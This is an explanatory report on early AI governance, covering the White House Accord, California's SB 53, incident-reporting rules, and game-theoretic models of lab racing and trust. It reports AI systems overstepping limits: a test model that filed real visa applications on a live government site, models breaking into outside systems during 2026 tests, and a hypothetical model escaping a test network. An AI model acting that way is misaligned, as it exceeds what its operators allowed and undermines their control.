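# Early Steps in AI Governance: Voluntary Commitments, National Rules, Communication Between Labs and Incident Reporting

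## What are the early measures, and what are they meant to achieve?

AI governance is the rules, institutions and working habits through which governments, companies and the public try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Its most contested part concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Governments have not agreed on binding international rules for these models. In the meantime, they and the companies rely on smaller measures: public promises about safety, national and American state laws, communication between competing labs, and reports to the authorities when a model does harm or gets around the limits set for it.

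As of early December 2026, no binding global agreement specific to frontier AI exists. The closest is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which covers AI in general and concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. It will not enter into force until five parties ratify it, including at least three Council member states. By September 2026 only the European Union had done so, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have signed, which commits them to little more than not defeating the treaty's purpose. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement founding a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, but the terms in China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization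 signed* (2026) are general aims, with no rules for frontier models. In September, 22 political leaders, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada and Australia, issued a nonbinding call for mandatory testing and a possible new institution under the United Nations. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

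### Four kinds of measure

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company is not legally required to make. The most prominent one at the end of 2026 is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI). President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia. In the one-page accord, they endorsed monitoring inside each company, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor and a supervising committee of the board, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, so their companies have promised nothing under the accord, although both had joined an earlier round of promises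 in 2023.

Verifying a promise requires someone other than the promiser to check that it was kept. The Accord provides for this through a third-party audit, in which an outside body examines a developer's safety practices. But the developer hires the auditor, need not publish the findings, and faces no penalty for bad results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reported.

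Laws bind companies whether or not they agree. The main American example is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. Its logic is "trust but verify", a phrase from the study of that name that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank (Ziosi 2026). Companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies have the power to check the companies' claims. Much of this is done through the safety framework, a published document in which a company lists the model capabilities it considers dangerous and explains what it will do when a model reaches them. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

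Several jurisdictions define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, for example more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, because a company can count this before anyone knows what the finished model can do. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models, and some laws put heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above 500 million dollars. Congress can override any of the state laws by passing a federal law, which lawyers call preemption.

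Communication between labs is harder for outsiders to see. Labs usually communicate by continually sharing information about threats, weaknesses and dangerous capabilities, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The companies that made commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 promised to share information about risks and vulnerabilities, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), and the signers of the 2026 Accord agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The competing companies do the sharing themselves and bind only themselves, and under the reported terms no outsider is responsible for checking that it happens.

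Incident reporting means telling an authority about an event after it has happened, usually within a fixed time. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or escaped its intended limits. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The wording of these definitions matters in cases like one that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in October 2026. Anthropic's testers had assigned a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government.

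The episode was probably an incident under guidance that three federal agencies published that same month, even though nobody outside the developer suffered any evident harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the agencies' definition, which covers an AI agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the controls its operator put in place, whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected. The definition excludes events caused mainly by an outsider's hidden instructions. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies would more likely have classed the episode as a near miss if a network filter had blocked the model on its way to the live website.

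The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and NIST, the federal standards institute, published the guidance and opened channels for companies to report both kinds voluntarily. SB 53 and similar state laws are stricter, requiring frontier developers to report what they call "critical safety incidents". The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that Trump created in October 2026, falls between these two approaches. It has announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but in the middle of that month it was still designing its process for receiving disclosures.

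### Voluntary rules and binding law

In practice, the difference between a promise and a law often lies in the verbs. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, compares the Accord's wording with that of CFIUS agreements. Any agreement that CFIUS makes with a company to reduce a risk must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, so government lawyers write "will" or "shall". The Accord's signers wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, wording that makes a breach impossible to prove. They use "will" only when promising to meet regularly on standards, so the lab-to-lab clause is the firmest part of the text.

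Deadlines can make a voluntary promise easier to check, although no one can force a company to keep it. On 3 December 2026, officials and the signing companies agreed on dates, including the end of that month for having an internal team and an external auditor in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). From January 2027, anyone who can find out whether a company has hired an auditor can tell whether it kept that part of its promise.

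Governments also run voluntary schemes, which further blur the line between voluntary commitments and binding rules. In May 2026 several companies agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* noted that officials did not gain the power to block a release, but that the reviews could affect how and when a model reaches the public. The Accord's signers also acknowledged that lawmakers might one day write its measures into law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

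### What a measure can deliver before any agreement

An early measure may reduce risk immediately. For example, an outside tester might find that a model will help someone break into computer networks, and the developer could fix the problem before release. This would be worthwhile even if no treaty ever followed.

It may also produce information that lawmakers will need later. Hoefer argues that a large collection of reports, unlike a single strange event, can show which failures recur, which safeguards catch them, and which alarming behaviours in testing rarely lead to harm. Evaluators would then know what to test for, and insurers could see which precautions reduce losses.

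The remaining aim is trust, the expectation that the other side will do what it said. The Accord's declared purpose includes giving customers and the public greater confidence in advanced AI, but a reassuring text can raise confidence without making companies more trustworthy. Trust would be justified by a costly signal, an action that a trustworthy company would take but that would do an untrustworthy one too much harm. Signing a document that carries no penalties is a weak signal, because an untrustworthy company could easily do it too. Publishing an auditor's unfavourable findings could harm a company a great deal, so doing it would give rivals and regulators some evidence that the company can be trusted.

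A measure can deliver one of these benefits without the others. A confidential report to NIST may contain excellent information but tell the public nothing. A lab that quietly fixes a weakness lowers the risk from its own model, while its competitors keep releasing models with the same fault. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House and the leading companies agreed in August 2026 on a framework for government review of frontier models but kept the text private, which annoyed smaller labs. Such a review may well make models safer, but outsiders cannot judge whether it does.

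### Four relationships in which trust is at stake

Competing labs have commercial reasons to be wary of one another. A company that delays a model for safety may lose customers to one that does not, and a company that describes a weakness in its own system gives rivals useful information. The former CFIUS negotiator mainly complained that the Accord does not change the incentive to keep testing the limits of frontier capability.

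Frontier companies know far more about AI than governments do and, as the Carnegie paper acknowledges, hold much of the relevant expertise, so officials depend on them to be candid. But a candid account of what failed, and of what the engineers knew at the time, would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety agency. One remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that protects those who report honestly and early from some penalties.

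Governments distrust one another for older reasons, and the United States and China are the pair that matters most. Xiao (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that by September 2026 the two countries had gone more than two years without an official dialogue on AI. That month their presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Trump added that his country was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Rivals like these can still agree on confidence-building measures. These are limited steps, such as notifying the other side of an event, that lower the risk of misreading each other without restricting what either may build. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, called the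 new dialogue a confidence-building measure in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In the same article, the China analyst Paul Triolo pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. A government cannot warn the other about an incident it hasn't heard of, so trust between the two depends partly on each one's relations with its own industry.

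The public deals with all of these parties and is the least able to check any of them. People who use AI systems, or are affected by them, have to trust what a company says about its model and what a government says about its review. Public audit results and public rules would reduce that dependence, but each is either optional or missing in the American voluntary measures of 2026.

### The evidence dilemma

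Lawmakers who want to do more face what specialists call the evidence dilemma. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was written for California's governor, Gavin Newsom, after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. According to an article in the National Law Review, the report uses the term for the difficulty of governing systems without a large body of scientific evidence. It concludes from the history of the internet, consumer products and energy policy that early intervention matters. The Carnegie study of November 2026 argues that AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may entrench policies that do not work, while one that waits may leave society exposed to serious harm.

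The computation threshold illustrates the risk of acting early. If developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation, a definition that fitted the models of 2025 will miss some dangerous models a few years later, but companies will still be organising their compliance around it.

Waiting for evidence before acting also carries a risk, because evidence doesn't accumulate unless someone collects or reports it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside systems during tests, and PYMNTS reported that some of the affected organisations never noticed. If the developers had not disclosed the incidents, a government waiting for proof might not have learned of them.

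The Carnegie study proposes acting early in ways that generate the missing evidence, and it presents SB 53 as that kind of law. This is a reasonable answer, with two reservations. First, several of its advocates helped design it, since Singer, Ian Klaus and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar worked on both the California report and the Carnegie study. Second, a law for gathering evidence can also go wrong at the start. According to the study itself, California's first decisions on which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks must be and how to sort incoming incident reports are likely to shape the state's handling of risk for years. The study describes SB 53 as a first step and calls for stronger means of evaluation to follow.

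### Timeline, July 2023 to December 2026

- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Eight more companies join on 12 September.
- September 2024: Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047, as Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*, recalls. The Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature.
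- June 2025: The expert group that Newsom appointed publishes the California report.
- September 2025: SB 53 becomes law.
- May 2026: Companies agree to pre-release testing by the US Commerce Department. Trump and Xi Jinping agree in Beijing to begin a dialogue on AI.
- June 2026: Trump orders a voluntary scheme for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).
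- 16 July 2026: 29 countries sign the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization.
- August 2026: The White House and leading AI companies settle on the unpublished review framework.
- September 2026: 22 leaders call for control of frontier models on the 21st. Trump and Xi announce the incident channel late in the month, and six companies sign the White House Accord on the 29th.
- October 2026: Trump creates the Super Intelligence Force on the 4th. Federal agencies publish their guidance on control incidents and near misses.
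- November 2026: Trump and Xi, meeting in Shenzhen, agree that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.
- 3 December 2026: US officials and the Accord's signers set deadlines of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 for its first controls.

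## How can small steps build trust between rivals?

Each company that accepted the 3 December 2026 deadlines has to pay for an internal monitoring team and an outside auditor without knowing how seriously its competitors will take theirs. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help determine when such a company should go ahead, and which measures would change its decision rather than only sound reassuring.

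### Two labs and one safeguard

Suppose two labs are racing to release similar models, and each has a costly safeguard, such as three months of testing before release. Each lab must decide whether to keep its safeguard or cut it before finding out what the other has decided. A lab's payoff, in arbitrary units, depends on both decisions:

| | Rival keeps | Rival cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Lab keeps | 4 | 0 |
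| Lab cuts | 3 | 2 |

Both labs do best when both keep their safety measures. A lab that cuts them alone reaches the market first but with a riskier product, and gets a payoff of 3, while the other lab gets nothing. If both cut them, neither gains ground and both sell a less safe product.

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It is stable for both labs to keep their safeguards, because neither gains by cutting its own. It is also stable for both to cut them, because restoring a safeguard alone lowers a lab's payoff from 2 to 0. Two labs can therefore get stuck in the risky outcome even if both would prefer the safe one.

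Suppose a lab thinks there is a probability p that its rival will keep its safeguard. The lab's expected payoff is 4p if it keeps its own safeguard and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, if it cuts it. Keeping is better when p is above 2/3. A lab that thinks its rival is as likely to cut as to keep expects 2 from keeping and 2.5 from cutting, so it cuts.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield applied this kind of reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI. They list five factors that favour cooperation: higher trust (p) and an improvement in each of the four payoffs. In the example, moving any one payoff by one unit in the helpful direction lowers the trust a lab needs from 2/3 to 1/2. Customers might pay more for tested models, which would raise the 4 to 5. Government contracts reserved for tested models might raise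 the 0 to 1. Liability for accidents might lower the 3 to 2, and the prospect of harsh regulation for the whole industry might lower the 2 to 1. So a measure can help cooperation by reducing the trust it requires, even if no one becomes more trusting.

### What makes a signal informative

Suppose there are two types of lab. A trustworthy lab has the payoffs in the table, so it will keep its safeguard if it expects its rival to do the same. An untrustworthy lab values being the only one to cut its safeguard at 5, more than the 4 it gets when both labs keep theirs, and will cut whatever it expects its rival to do. Nobody can see a lab's type directly, but others can watch what it does, such as whether it publishes an auditor's unfavourable findings.

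A rival can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to calculate how much to trust a lab that publishes. Suppose half of 100 labs are trustworthy, and 80 per cent of the trustworthy labs publish but only 20 per cent of the untrustworthy ones do. Then 40 trustworthy labs and 10 untrustworthy ones publish, so the probability that a lab that publishes is trustworthy rises from 0.5 to 40/50, or 0.8, which is above the 2/3 threshold. For a lab that doesn't publish, the probability falls to 0.2. If both types published equally often, the probability would stay at 0.5 however many labs published.

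The effect of a signal also depends on how much trust there is at the start. If only one lab in five is trustworthy, the same signal raises trust to just 0.5. A second, independent signal of the same quality would raise it to 0.8. Overcoming deep suspicion therefore takes a series of signals. Even a dramatic gesture is unlikely to be enough on its own unless untrustworthy labs would almost never make it.

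Public statements are weak signals by this measure. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, faced the question of whether he would support a pause that all his rivals were certain to join. He replied, "I think so," and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well. Both expressed the preferences of the assurance game. But a dishonest lab could give that answer as easily as an honest one, just as it could sign the White House Accord, so the answer should hardly change anyone's estimate.

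In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd shows that trustworthy states can use signals to reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. One of his cases is Mikhail Gorbachev's attempt to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

The two labs show why that condition matters. Suppose a lab's rival will keep its safeguard if it believes the lab is trustworthy, and otherwise both will cut theirs. Being believed raises a trustworthy lab's payoff from 2 to 4, a gain of 2, and an untrustworthy lab's from 2 to 5, a gain of 3. A signal that lowers both types' payoffs by the same amount therefore can't single out the trustworthy lab. If the signal takes away 1, both types will send it, and if it takes away 2.5, only the untrustworthy lab will. Even a large donation to safety research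 doesn't by itself prove that a lab is trustworthy, and it may be a better investment for an untrustworthy lab than for a trustworthy one.

A step helps build trust if it hurts an untrustworthy lab more than an honest one. Admitting an independent inspector might lower an honest lab's payoff by 1, for staff time, and a dishonest lab's by 4, because the inspector would find the missing tests. The honest lab would end up with 3, which is better than the 2 it would get without reassuring its rival. The dishonest lab would end up with 1, so it would refuse the inspection.

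*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) reports laboratory experiments that tested Kydd's model and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. This is evidence that people respond to costly signals in roughly the way the theory describes, but it doesn't establish how large a signal a company with billions of dollars at stake would need to see before trusting a rival.

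### Starting small

A signal strong enough to convince a rival may be too dangerous to send. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way round this for the nuclear powers, which he named graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* describes how one side announces a small conciliatory move, then makes it without waiting for a bargain. If the other side responds in kind, the next move can be bigger, a process Osgood called an arms race in reverse.

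An AI lab might do the equivalent by announcing that on a certain date it will give its competitors a report on one class of security failure, delivering the report on that date, and then seeing how they respond. The announcement matters because the rivals can check whether the lab did what it said, and can't mistake the report for an accident or a leak.

At a tenth of the stakes, the payoffs are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. The lab still needs trust of 2/3 before keeping its commitment is the better choice in that round. But a lab whose trust is only 1/2 now gives up an expected 0.05 by keeping it, instead of 0.5, and it learns something about its rival. If the rival turns out to be trustworthy, that information is worth far more than 0.05 in the full-sized round that follows.

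An untrustworthy rival can also gain by playing fair until the stakes are high. If it plays fair in the small round and cheats in the large one, it gets 0.4 and then 5, for a total of 5.4. If it cheats at once, it gets 0.5 and then only 2, because its rival no longer trusts it. Good conduct in small matters is therefore weak evidence of how a company will act when its future is at stake.

Dividing the large round into smaller stages helps. If the labs use ten stages, each a tenth of the size, a lab that cheats gains 0.1 at that stage and loses 0.2 at every later one. It does best to wait until the last stage, where the damage is small. Askell and colleagues make the same argument about openness. They think it works best when the parties increase it gradually, because that reduces the temptation to defect at any one point.

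Some steps need hardly any trust because they are worth taking whatever the rival does. A government that requires its own companies to report incidents learns something useful even if no other government does the same. Because it benefits either way, rivals can infer less from such a step about its intentions towards them. They can still infer something if a government that meant to hide accidents would have avoided the step.

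### When cutting alone pays best

Now suppose that both labs value cutting alone at 5. A lab then gets 5 by cutting and 4 by keeping if its rival keeps, and 2 by cutting and 0 by keeping if its rival cuts. In a single round, trust is not enough, because a lab that is certain its rival will keep still does better by cutting. Both labs cut and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both kept. Reassurance cannot solve this prisoner's dilemma, because the labs' problem is no longer doubt about each other.

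The best-known account of why AI development might look like this is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out their model. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins the race. In the harshest case, losing is as bad for a team as disaster. If the leader's capability is then 0.8 and the follower's is 0.5, the follower will drop all its precautions and score 0.5. The leader can win with a safety level of just under 0.3, so the winning system has about a 70 per cent chance of ending in disaster. The danger grows as the gap between the teams narrows, and if the leader is only 0.05 ahead, the figure is about 95 per cent.

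Researchers dispute whether real labs face an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, and the answer may vary with the subject. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from game-theoretic scenarios, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt, an assurance game. Two labs might therefore be able to agree on how to test models but not on how fast to build them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma reading even for the race itself, because racing sacrifices safety and makes opponents more likely to race. Askell and colleagues add that being first is not always an advantage, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

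Whether rival labs settle on working safely depends heavily on how dangerous they believe their work to be. The theoretical part of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) compares developers that always work safely with developers that always work unsafely and may lose everything as a result. In this model, mutual safety is stable only if the chance of that loss is at least about 52 per cent. Mutual recklessness is also stable until the chance reaches about 92 per cent, above which mutual safety is the only stable outcome. The figures come from invented payoffs, but they illustrate how evidence about danger can change labs' incentives, apart from any effect it has on trust.

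*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a very large danger might not stop the race. In its model, the winner gains a sizeable advantage, and players race however large the catastrophe is. If a disaster would hurt a lab equally whoever caused it, and its rival will press on regardless, the size of the disaster gives the lab no reason to hold back. This conclusion depends on the assumption about the rival. If restraint by one lab would lead the other to slow down, the danger does give the lab a reason to hold back.

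### Penalties, and a law that reaches only one lab

An outside penalty can make keeping worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma, which trust alone cannot do. Its effect depends on the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that the authorities catch the lab and impose it. Suppose both labs face the same expected penalty. If it is between 1 and 2, cutting against a rival that keeps is worth less than 4, so keeping becomes the best reply to keeping, while cutting is still the best reply to cutting. The game is then an assurance game again, and the trust each lab needs is 2 minus the expected penalty. An expected penalty of 4/3, for example, brings back the original threshold of 2/3. If the expected penalty is above 2, keeping is best whatever the rival does, so trust no longer matters.

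A fine of 6 units with a one-in-four chance of detection gives an expected penalty of 1.5. Doubling the chance of detection raises the expected penalty to 3 without changing the fine. This is a strong argument for audits and reporting duties, which are usually easier to expand than fines. Askell and colleagues cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the American nuclear industry inspects itself. Observers generally rate it above a similar scheme in the chemical industry, possibly because a government regulator backs it with the power to impose sanctions.

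The situation is different if the law applies to one lab but not the other, as when a state regulates a developer whose main competitor is abroad.

| Value of cutting alone | Expected penalty on the regulated lab | Regulated lab | Unregulated lab | Payoffs (regulated, unregulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | keeps | keeps | 4 and 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | cuts | cuts | 0.5 and 2 |
| 5 | 3 | keeps | cuts | 0 and 5 |

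In the assurance game, a law that binds only one lab works well. The unregulated lab knows that its rival will keep its safety precautions, and that certainty is enough for it to keep its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, the regulated lab either cuts its precautions anyway and is fined, or keeps them and loses everything to a careless rival. In the second case, it would have good reason to lobby against the law or move out of its reach.

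### Repetition and fast reporting

Labs face each other again with each new model, so they can punish each other for cutting safeguards, and a prisoner's dilemma that is hopeless in one round may become manageable over many. The simplest punishment is the grim trigger, in which each lab keeps its safeguard until it sees the other cut its own, then drops it permanently.

The threat works only if the labs care enough about the future. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit received in the next round. A δ of 0.5 may mean that a lab is impatient, or that it sees only an even chance of a next round. Keeping the commitment forever is worth 4/(1 − δ). If the rival notices after one round, cheating is worth 5 once and 2 in every later round, for a total of 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ) today. Keeping the commitment is at least as good as cheating when δ is 1/3 or more.

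If the rival needs two rounds to notice, a lab that cheats collects 5 twice before the punishment begins. The condition for cooperation becomes δ² ≥ 1/3, so δ must be at least about 0.58. The minimum rises to about 0.76 with a four-round delay and 0.91 with a twelve-round delay. Two labs with a δ of 0.5 would cooperate if cheating were discovered after one round, since keeping the agreement is worth 8 and cheating is worth 7. With a two-round delay, cheating is worth 8.5, so neither lab would keep the agreement. This is the formal case for fast reporting. Nobody knows how to make a company more patient, but a reporting deadline can shorten the time a lab can cheat before it is punished.

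If a law binds only one lab and the expected penalty is above 2, that lab will never cut, even to punish its rival for cheating. The rival knows this, so it can cut in every round without fear of retaliation.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) built a richer version of the repeated game in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose how fast to advance their capabilities while safety knowledge improves at a steady pace. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the risk of disaster is low, no arrangement to keep capabilities in step with safety knowledge can hold. At intermediate levels of risk, either restraint or racing can be stable. If the risk is high enough, racing at full speed regardless of the other firm's position is no longer stable.

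They then let the firms hide their latest models for a fixed time before release. A firm that secretly races during that time builds up a lead before its rival can respond. If safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed, six months of concealment gives the racing firm a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress. In part of the intermediate range of risk, restraint breaks down if the delay exceeds a certain maximum. They suggest that firms let outside evaluators such as METR, an organisation that studies dangerous capabilities, track their unreleased work from inside. Both firms may still race whatever the delay, so quick detection makes restraint sustainable but does not ensure that either firm begins it.

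Detecting a rival's stop faster can even do harm. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can't restart development once they stop, and each firm fears its rival may be the kind that never stops. In one worked case, each thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational. If news of a stop takes more than 2.3 times the average time to disaster, both firms stopping at once is one possible outcome. If the news arrives a little faster than that, each firm prefers to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither ever stops. Stopping first is worthwhile only when the news takes less than about 0.56 times the average time to disaster. Partial transparency may therefore do more harm than none, at least between rivals that barely trust each other.

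### Misreadings and confidence-building measures

The grim trigger assumes that each lab sees correctly what the other has done. Suppose instead that in every round there is a 5 per cent chance that one lab mistakes an accident or a rumour for cheating. The chance that cooperation lasts 20 rounds is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, even if neither lab ever cheats. If phone calls between the labs cut the chance of error to 1 per cent, the figure rises to 82 per cent. A more forgiving response would also help, but it would let a lab that did cheat get away with more.

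Confidence-building measures, which grew out of Cold War dealings between states, are meant to build trust between rivals. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI's geopolitics team ran with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. Its co-authors include people from Anthropic and Microsoft. Workshop participants proposed crisis hotlines, incident sharing, system cards (published descriptions of models' abilities and limits), marks that identify AI-generated content, joint exercises and shared tests. Hotlines make rivals less likely to misread each other, and incident sharing can help others notice a failure sooner.

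Shoker and colleagues recommend beginning with small, voluntary measures because they involve fewer parties than a treaty and are easier to negotiate. Governments that would not risk their reputation on a treaty may accept a voluntary measure, which they can revise as the technology changes. It can "start small" and grow into formal rules. But the same flexibility lets either side abandon it when it becomes inconvenient. A hotline, for example, helps only if both sides are willing to communicate. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military declined a hotline call from the American defence secretary.

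Shoker and colleagues note that outsiders often cannot verify system cards, and that military adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or play down a model's abilities. The workshop proposed combining the cards with joint testing, which lets the other side observe those abilities directly.

### More rivals, changing rivals and revealing who is ahead

Games with two labs make cooperation look easier than it would be in an industry with several competitors. Suppose that one lab cutting corners is enough to spoil the benefit for those that keep their commitments, that labs decide independently, and that a lab needs to be at least 2/3 confident that all its rivals will keep their commitments before it keeps its own. A lab that trusts each rival at 0.8 has enough confidence if it faces one rival. With two rivals, the chance that both will keep their commitments is 0.64, just below the threshold.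 With five, it is 0.33, and the lab would need to trust each of them at about 0.92. The problem is smaller when labs can observe each other well. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if every firm sees immediately when another stops, their reasoning about why firms stop at a certain level of danger extends to any number of firms. Hotlines are harder to extend to more parties. Shoker and colleagues warn that with three major military powers, one might exploit crisis communication between the other two.

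Others also learn about a lab from its signals, but the lab may later change its leaders, run short of money or drop behind. Suppose that a trustworthy lab has a 10 per cent chance of turning untrustworthy in each quarter. Trust that stood at 0.8 after a good signal falls to 0.72 after three months and to about 0.65 after six, below the threshold again. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that players' position in the race affected how safely they played, so trustworthiness may depend partly on who is winning. Labs then need to renew their signals, and there is more reason to doubt a promise when the company that made it has just lost its lead. Askell and colleagues add that a company may defect unintentionally, by failing to invest in safety because it did not foresee the consequences.

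Disclosure raises the hardest problem, because it may reveal who is ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) concluded that the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) found that hiding capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain. The difference comes mostly from timing. In the 2016 model, each team chooses its safety level once, so learning about a close competitor can only lead it to cut corners. In the 2026 model, firms keep watching each other and can respond, so the same knowledge deters secret racing. Labs that expect many more rounds should therefore gain from openness about capabilities, while labs that believe the race is nearly over may become more reckless.

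Rivals can reduce the risk by sharing information about conduct and safety while withholding what would help others build a stronger model. Shoker and colleagues think this is feasible because safety research and performance research are largely separate, and they note that commercial labs already publish much of their safety work. Safety information is hardest to separate from information about capabilities in the most serious incidents. If a lab reports that its model found an unknown flaw and escaped from a test network, it also tells competitors how capable the model is.

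## Have AI companies kept their safety promises?

A company's record on past promises helps people decide whether to believe new ones. AI companies have made public safety promises to governments since July 2023. At the end of 2024, outsiders could confirm that 16 companies had kept just over half of their promises to the White House. By the middle of 2026, four leading developers had weakened their most demanding promise, which was to stop if a model became too dangerous.

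### From Washington to Seoul

In July 2023, AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) groups them under safety, security and public trust. For safety, companies promised to red-team their models (have people attack them to find out what harm they can do) and to work towards sharing information about dangers with one another and with governments. For security, they promised to protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could use to run a copy) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. For public trust, they promised to mark AI-made audio and images, to publish what their models can and cannot do, to research risks to society, and to apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

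The wording of the commitments gave companies a lot of leeway. For the first seven signers, they applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so weaker new models weren't covered. For the eight companies that signed in September 2023, they applied to models more powerful than the company's own best. Apple became the sixteenth signer in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, but nobody set up a way to check whether they did.

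In November 2024, after Trump had won the election on a promise to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, reporters asked all 16 companies whether they would stick to their pledges. Only some explicitly said yes, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Trump later repealed the order. Nobody withdrew the companies' promises, but the administration that had asked for them had left office.

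By then many of the same companies had made a firmer promise. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. This group was more international, with Mistral from France, Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. It also included xAI, which had promised nothing in 2023. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would state what level of risk the company would not tolerate, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Unlike the White House commitments, this promise had a deadline and would produce a document that anyone could look for.

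Anthropic had published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. These frameworks usually consist of if-then rules. For example, a company might test new models for signs that they could give real help to someone with modest scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. If the tests find such signs, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it releases the model or, in some cases, before it trains a stronger one.

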